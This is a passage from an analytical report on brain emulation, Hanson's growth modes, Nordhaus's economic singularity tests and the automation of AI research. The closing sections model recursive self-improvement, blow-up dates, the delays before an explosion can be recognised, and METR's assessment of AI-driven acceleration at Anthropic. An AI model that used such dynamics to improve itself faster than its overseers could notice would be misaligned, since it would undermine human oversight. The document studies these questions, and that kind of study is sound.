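| Human | About 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³ |

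The five microscopes used in the mouse project would need more than half a million years to photograph a human brain at the same pace. More and faster microscopes would shorten this, and costs are falling. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 for the original roundworm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1, the price that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for about 2030.

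Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from having people correct the software's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to photograph a whole mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better AI could remove much of the checking cost.

### Why a wiring map is not a working brain

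A wiring map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a modeller still has to find out, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Chemicals that spread through the brain also change how whole groups of neurons respond. Roundworms show how much these details matter, since models reproduced only particular behaviours almost forty years after biologists published the worms' complete wiring in 1986.

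To fill in the missing numbers, researchers have to record neurons in a living brain, ideally the one they will later slice. As of 2025, nobody had recorded every neuron in an animal's brain individually. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a roundworm's neurons. A complete recording might not be enough, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow down the settings by switching neurons on or off and watching how the others react.

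Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's, so closing that gap would take about 51 years at that pace. The shorter summary gives a slower rate for data collection, fivefold per decade, at which it would take 86 years. Emulating a human brain sooner would probably require a way to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, which nobody has yet.

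A fly model attracted a lot of attention in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had connected a model of a complete fly brain to a virtual body. In Eon's video, the virtual fly follows a taste towards some banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

Eon Systems' own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into signals to sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "walk", whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The virtual fly's vision barely affects its behavior, and the model largely lacks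 learning, hunger and hormones.

The video therefore doesn't show that a fly's wiring is enough to make it walk. It may not show an emulation at all. By the 2025 review's definition, even a minimal emulation has to represent the different types of neuron, whereas the main brain model in Eon's fly gives every neuron the same basic electrical properties. (The neuroscientist Philip Shiu led the work on that model, worked on Eon's fly, owns shares in the company and is one of the review's five authors.)

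After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. "We have not uploaded flies," Mineault wrote. He reported that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and made little use of its eyes.

A real fly emulation could come fairly soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that brains with under a million neurons could be emulated within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Work on mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage in 2025, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large investment could change these dates more than it would in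 most fields.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, has argued for decades that copyable workers would transform the economy. Part of his case comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his 2000 revision, he preferred a formula with three modes of growth.

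| Mode | Time for output to double | Speedup over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

Growth within each mode is exponential, so output never becomes infinite, unlike population in the 1960 equation. But if another mode arrived with a similar speedup, the economy would double every week or two. In one case Hanson worked through, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

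Copyable workers could explain such a jump because, as Scott Alexander said of AI researchers, money could buy more of them without anyone waiting for children to grow up. The economy could then double as fast as its factories and power stations could reproduce themselves.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described a future with brain emulations, which he calls "ems". He expects cheap ems within perhaps a century. In his scenario, companies train one em for a job and copy it as often as they like, and competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running them. The economy may double every few weeks. Most ems are copied from a few hundred unusually productive people. Ordinary humans lose their jobs and live on whatever investments they own.

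An intelligence explosion would require better minds as well as more of them. Emulated researchers could alter copies of themselves, test them, and keep the changes that worked. Each new generation would take as long as one test, rather than the years a child takes to grow up.

### A pattern with two transitions

Hanson's table contains only two speedups, far too few to show how much a third might vary. He adds an earlier mode, in which animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, but accepts that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. The foraging figure is also uncertain because, for the time before 10,000 BC, it depends on two rough population estimates.

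The number of growth modes depends on the formula. A simpler formula fits the history almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it needs four modes, including one that Hanson found hard to interpret. It gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. In his separate economic model of machine intelligence, as quoted by a sceptical reader on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, output doubles every 18 months.

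The predicted dates are even less reliable. One version of the calculation puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, years that had passed without one, and others put it as late as 2120 or 2162. Hanson also tested both formulas on data that stopped in 1900. The simpler formula predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula predicted only 22-fold.

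Growth since then is another test of the preferred formula, which puts the economy halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, growing by nearly 6% a year on the way to more than 11%. The world economy has actually grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades.

Growth has sped up enormously before and could do so again, whether history shows separate modes or the continuous acceleration that Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also considers possible. But two transitions are too few to reliably predict the date or speed of the next one, and neither involved copying brains.

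### Whether the copy is the same person

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three kinds of success that people often confuse: an emulation might do a person's job, have conscious experiences, and be a continuation of the person whose brain it came from. Hanson's economy requires only the first, while surviving by uploading requires the other two.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive by being copied. On one view, a person continues wherever their memories, character and plans continue, so a good enough copy is a way to survive. On another, a person is a living animal and doesn't survive as a copy, because the animal dies before its brain is sliced for scanning.

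Chalmers, whose 2010 paper also covers uploading, gives arguments for and against the view that you would survive the process. If a scanner copied you without harming you, you would still be sitting in the chair, and the mind in the computer would seem to be somebody else. Destroying your brain during the scan would hardly turn that other mind into you. But if surgeons replaced your neurons with electronic equivalents, one at a time over several years, and you noticed nothing, it would be hard to name the moment when you stopped existing. Doing the same thing faster shouldn't change whether you survive.

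Two copies of a person can't both be identical to the original. In the 1980s, the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that each might still preserve everything the original had reason to care about. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* allows for this by counting a "surviving continuer" as a success.

No experiment on a finished emulation could show whether the person who was scanned had survived. The copy would remember lying down for the scan and would sincerely say it was that person either way. Uploading is a radical form of human enhancement if the person survives, but if not, a company that emulates its staff has replaced them with copies.

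### AI came first

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI, in that researchers could measure how far they still had to go, but they warned that AI might overtake emulation. By December 2026 AI systems could do much of the intellectual work that Hanson expected of brain emulations, but nobody had fully emulated even a fly.

An AI system is already a program, so its owner can copy it without scanning anybody. If copyable workers can start a new growth mode, AI will probably do so first, and human emulations would arrive in an economy that had already changed. Emulations might also be expensive to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory, far more memory than current AI models use.

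Some people still hope that emulations could make AI safer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines using them to supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while superintelligence is being developed. Like researchers born from selected embryos, the copies would probably come too late unless AI development slowed down. AI could speed up the neuroscience, and it already does most of the tracing of neurons, but the slow work of recording living brains would still be necessary.

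### Enhancement as both cause and content

In *The Age of Em*, human enhancement causes the singularity. People copied into computers produce the sudden growth and make up most of the society that follows. Unlike Kurzweil's merger, this scenario requires no superhuman machine, only large numbers of ordinary human minds.

Very few people would be enhanced, however. If most ems are copies of a few hundred originals, nearly everyone alive during the singularity would keep the same body and brain but lose their job. If AI starts the new growth mode instead, emulation would not be the cause of the singularity, though people could still choose to have their brains copied once machines have made it possible.

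## Nordhaus's tests for a singularity in economic data

If copyable workers or self-improving machines were about to transform the economy, the effect should eventually appear in ordinary statistics. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, worked out which statistics to watch. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) treated the singularity as accelerating change and defined its arrival as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. He concluded that it was not near, kept that conclusion in a 2017 revision, and published the final version in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021).

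### Elasticity of substitution

Cheap computing doesn't by itself make an economy grow quickly. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but computing can't replace food, and factories still need labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argued that the effect on growth depends on how readily people replace other goods and inputs with computing as it gets cheaper.

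Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a country spends 10% of its money on computing, and the price of computing relative to everything else keeps halving. The table shows computing's share of spending.

| Times the price has halved | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
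| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.35% | 10% | 78% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 10% | 95% |

When the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computing each time the price halves, so they spend the same amount on it. At 1.25 they buy about 2.4 times as much, and computing gradually comes to make up most of the economy. At 0.75 they buy only about 1.7 times as much, and computing becomes almost free, so further improvements in it hardly matter.

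### Spending and production

Nordhaus described two ways in which an elasticity above 1 could speed up growth, one of which works through what consumers buy. Total consumption grows at the average rate of productivity growth across industries, weighted by spending. If productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, an economy that spends 2% of its money on information and the rest on handicrafts grows by 0.2% a year. If spending shifts entirely to information, growth reaches 10% but can't go higher, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Nordhaus (2017) therefore stopped calling this a singularity.

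The other works through production, and here growth has no ceiling. Let K be the amount of information capital (computers, software and so on), A its productivity, L labour, and θ capital's share of income. Then

growth of output = θ × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − θ) × growth of L

With an elasticity above 1, θ rises towards 1 and labour drops out of the equation. Output is then proportional to A × K. If people invest a fixed share of output in new capital, capital grows at a rate proportional to A. When A improves by 10% a year, capital's growth rate also rises by 10% a year, so that rate doubles about every seven years. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

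Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a 10% annual improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were rising by 200% a year by year 80, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

Here the growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows as a double exponential and stays finite at every date. Ord argues that modellers of an intelligence explosion have neglected this kind of growth because their usual equation has no case between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

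### The tests and their results

Nordhaus applied seven tests to American data in 2015. In 2017 he dropped the tests on capital goods prices and wages, and added tests on the elasticity and on hidden productivity gains. The table combines both versions.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
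| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive, with the threshold around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
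| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, with the threshold more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use computers, because statisticians have missed improvements in the computers | Only the computer and electronics industry itself stood out | Negative |

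Nordhaus estimated how far off a singularity is by extending trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. The share was about 40% in 2015, and at 0.47 points a year it would take another 85 years to get there. In the model, though, the share rises faster as growth picks up, so a straight line probably gives too late a date if the model is right. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

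The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most, and it is the value economists know least about. Published estimates run from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour over time, and 0.66 if it steadily favours one of them. An elasticity above 1 points towards a singularity and one below 1 points away from it, so the result depends on which assumption about technology is used. Nordhaus concluded that the data provide little or no evidence on this question.

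### The weak-link argument

Nordhaus's model treats all labour as one input. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, look at the economy's separate parts and argue that growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Farming in rich countries, by contrast, became so productive that food shrank to a small share of the economy, and better farming now adds little to growth.

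To see how much the remaining human work could limit growth, suppose machines do some tasks for free, while people move to the others without getting any better at them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s)² times its old level, where s is the share of spending that used to go to the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest possible increase in output |
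| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour |

The limit is tight when machines do half the work but very loose when they do nearly all of it. A hundredfold rise over fifty years would mean growth of nearly 10% a year. The weak-link argument is therefore much stronger against an explosion soon than against large changes within a lifetime.

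Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and fitted it to the history of automation. Growth in the model accelerates, but "remarkably" slowly, because people still limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks. To illustrate this, Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

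Jones still considers faster growth quite possible. His fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed a dozen arguments for and against expecting growth about ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. The case for it resembles Hanson's for brain emulations, with AI and robots as the copyable workers. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 and produces $50,000 worth of goods a year. If its owners spend 30% of that on more machine workers, the number of machines grows by 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear, and output grows with it, even if technology doesn't improve. If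 the machines also get cheaper or do research, growth speeds up.

This works only if the machines need no human help. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit. People might keep inventing tasks that machines can't yet do, which would preserve some weak links. Nordhaus replied that truly superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared.

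Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warned against placing much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They also objected that critics who cite physical limits or scarce resources rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. That criticism is fair for many objections, but Jones and Tonetti do quantify theirs. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* instead disputes the underlying theory, in which output can keep rising in step with capital. Its author also expects AI to speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less.

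A newer model gives a reason to doubt the conclusion Nordhaus draws from his elasticity test. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data that the economy produces. More capital yields more data, and more data makes the capital more productive. Either effect alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite at a definite date, even if capital and labour are initially poor substitutes. An elasticity below 1 in past data would therefore not rule out a singularity, since machines may later learn to do tasks that only people could do at the time.

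### The readings in 2025 and 2026

Economists at Stanford have turned the tests into a monthly scoreboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's six final tests, adds other indicators, and compares each one with its level in 2010. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; energy use; capital's share of the whole supply chain in electronics, and in the industry where it is highest |
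| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In May, its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong. Real interest rates have since moved from neutral to mild.

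The two "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. An indicator is rated strong if it is higher than 95% of the values expected had its trend stopped in 2010. Both indicators were already rising long before modern AI and have continued to rise. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, about two of the twelve indicators would be expected to rate as mild or strong by chance.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because a singularity might raise or lower the ratio. The ratio might rise while companies built a great deal of capital that could not yet replace many workers, then fall as each machine produced more and more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

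Estimates of recent productivity growth differ. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the past decade's average, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks companies are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put the 2025 figure at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the US Congressional Budget Office has already added gains from AI to its forecasts. Even 2.7% is ordinary by historical standards and far below what Nordhaus's threshold would require.

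Investment has clearly changed. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They reason that companies would not risk bankruptcy by spending this much unless they expected profits to match, and calculate that the spending implies a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity. The spending is good evidence of what the companies expect, but their expectations could be wrong.

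An investment boom alone could produce most of the recent movement. Buying servers raises the share of information equipment even if they are used poorly. Data centres need electricity, and heavy borrowing to build them can push up interest rates. Their construction also counts as output. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. The share of information equipment has only returned to its level of the early 2000s, just after the internet boom, and no singularity followed then.

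Total factor productivity is a better test because it leaves out growth that comes from adding labour or capital. So far it shows no break from recent levels, though this could change once companies have reorganised around AI.

The supply-chain indicator measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital, including at suppliers and their suppliers. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making machines without paid human labour. In electronics, the figure is flat or falling slightly.

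These readings are a good reason to doubt that an economic singularity had begun by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about the next few decades. The tests would give early warning if AI spread gradually through the economy, but little warning if one new system could suddenly do most jobs.

### Changes that output would miss

Human life could change fundamentally while output grew at its usual pace. National accounts value goods at their prices, so a cheap invention can matter enormously but add very little to measured output. If eight billion people each paid a dollar a year for a pill that stopped ageing, annual sales would total $8 billion, a tiny fraction of the world economy. Longer working lives would raise output later, but most of the pill's benefit would never appear in the output figures.

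Coey (2025) similarly argues that weak links could keep total growth slow even if AI transformed whole industries and greatly raised living standards, because spending would move to the industries that had improved least. Averages can also hide changes that matter a great deal to some people. In the Stanford payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since the release of ChatGPT, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations has shrunk by 3.8% a year. Researchers still disagree about how much AI has contributed to these changes.

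Nordhaus doubted that free digital services were producing a boom that economic data missed. He assumed that Americans spend an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and gain $9 an hour over what they would otherwise be doing. He put the unmeasured value at $135 billion a year, though his assumptions give about $400 billion. Even the higher figure would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over twenty years. Older inventions such as anaesthetics and indoor plumbing also brought huge benefits that nobody counted.

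A singularity in either of the other two senses would be even harder to detect in output data. An intelligence explosion could begin inside one company and produce minds whose plans nobody could foresee, months or years before the economy grew any faster.

### Enhancement as better labour

Nordhaus's threshold is unrelated to human enhancement because it depends on capital replacing people, enhanced or not. He mentions enhancement in his 2015 and 2017 papers only when he imagines a rogue nation sending genetically engineered "super-humans" to fight alongside robots.

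Enhanced workers would count as extra labour in Nordhaus's equation. Once capital took 80% of income, making everyone 10% more productive would raise output by only about 2%. If weak links limited output instead, making people 10% more productive at the tasks only they could do would raise output by about 10%. Enhancement would therefore raise output most in an economy that never reached a singularity.

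## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Economic data could miss the start of an intelligence explosion, so AI companies' own research is the place to look for one. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, including code for the models that will replace them. This is an early, partial version of the loop Good described in 1965, in which machines design better machines. Companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how fast this loop runs.

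### From AI labour to better AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems do more research, faster, and that research produces still better AI systems. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved program to work on the next improvement almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Its co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know more than outsiders do but whose employers gain if investors expect rapid progress.

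OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes AI that does research as well as an expert and costs no more to run than today's systems. It also counts copies of one system as separate researchers, although they would share the same blind spots.

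To see whether the loop would speed up, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage rate at which a research staff of fixed size can improve it.

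Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The equation becomes

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, so that added labour outruns the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Economists state the same condition with the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1. (This r differs from the r in Ord's equation, which was the whole exponent. The exponent here is 1 + λ − β, and it passes 1 exactly when λ/β does.)

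### How well anyone knows r

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from that pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

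The table compares this with two lower values of r, keeping β at 1.01.

| Time needed | r = 0.73 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.6 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 20 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine doublings | About 8 years | About 3.4 years | About 17 months |

The lowest value is a serious possibility. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values at which the loop would slow down.

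The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The theory behind the equation normally assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. If λ is 1 but r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up still happens, but takes about 23 months. The second correction is easier to defend. In a period of steady growth, the equation makes r equal to the growth rate of software divided by that of research labour, so past growth is better evidence about r, the ratio of λ to β, than about either one separately.

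Chan and colleagues list other reasons to doubt the estimates of r. Computing power grew very quickly during the years that supplied the data, and some improvements credited to software may have worked only because computers were getting bigger, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by how many people published papers in each subfield, a rough measure that could err in either direction.

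Even a perfect estimate would describe only the range of A that researchers have already observed. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far off those limits are. Ord notes more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow growth in one stretch can give way to much faster growth in another. The estimates are moderate evidence that a fully automated loop would speed up at first, but the 17-month figure is much less certain than its derivation makes it look.

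### What could slow the loop

The equation already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, through β. It leaves out several other obstacles.

The most serious obstacle to a software explosion may be computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would share the same chips. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Wu found that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. Nobody knows whether experiments really have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small tests can miss methods that work well only at large scale.

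Training data is another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace. Companies have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming by training models on those of their own attempts that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research also gives quick, clear feedback, but biology often doesn't, so rapid self-improvement in programming could leave other abilities well behind.

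Some research tasks may stay hard to automate, and the slowest would then limit the whole process, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Davidson and three co-authors showed theoretically in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. There are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

Finally, a large training run can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in Chan's calculation, software would double about six times during one run, so a model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Companies could shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much either method can help.

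### Blow-up and delay

With an exponent of 1.39, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. If the loop runs in separate rounds, however, the length of each round must also shrink towards zero fast enough. Under Ord's theorem of August 2026, the total gain must also grow without limit, and bigger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The rounds keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so only a finite number finish before any given date. About 80 fit in the first five years and about 12,000 in the first ten. If each round makes the software 10% better, it is about 2,500 times better after five years, and after ten years the multiple has more than 500 digits. This growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches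 infinity in finite time. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, even a small fixed gain per round would reach infinity in finite time.

Some rounds of AI improvement are already very short. Rewriting the scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds, while designing a better training method takes months and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord expects the quickest rounds to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of the system. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, or how long each round takes. This would be more useful than another benchmark score for judging how explosive AI improvement could become.

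Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, used the central values from Chan and colleagues to work out a blow-up date, as an illustration and not a forecast. A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to an initial growth rate of 0.154 per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5). The equation then blows up after

1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months

Li and colleagues put the blow-up slightly before the date on which Chan and colleagues have progress running only ten times as fast. The dates differ because the two groups use the 4.5-month doubling time differently. Li and colleagues use it to set the initial growth rate, and since growth accelerates immediately, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, which moves the blow-up to month 19. In both models, progress becomes ten times as fast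 when nine tenths of the time to blow-up has passed.

Li and colleagues then added a delay between an improvement and its use by the AI researchers, to represent training and deployment time. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the blow-up. But with r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become a thousand times better would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better after the next doubling. Keeping the pace manageable would require a stronger limit than a delay, such as a shortage of chips.

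Their model also shows how hard an explosion might be to recognise. In it, new ideas arrive at random, and an observer sees every one and knows both the starting rate and how much an explosion would speed it up. If each idea improves the software by 1%, the observer needs about 6.6 months to tell an explosion from steady growth with a 5% risk of error, which leaves about ten months before the blow-up. If each idea doubles the quality of the software, recognition takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months. Real observers see model releases and test scores, not every idea, so they would probably need longer.

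### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

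The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
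| The same, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on when it is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's own figures from the spring of 2026, reports that growth speeds up 1.86-fold if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate is higher because a single large jump to the next model then dominates a short record.

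A doubling in the number of points gained per year is an acceleration on this index, but Ord explains that the same progress can look steady on another reasonable scale.

METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration. By that guess, Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI, instead of twice as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. This is the best evidence yet that the loop is working at all. It is much weaker evidence of an explosion, which requires progress to keep getting faster. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive by a fixed amount, progress could stay at twice its old speed indefinitely, and one year of data can't distinguish that from continuing acceleration.

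METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. This inference relies heavily on METR not having seen a bottleneck. A slow step may hardly matter while the other steps are also slow, but limit the whole process once they speed up.

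Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

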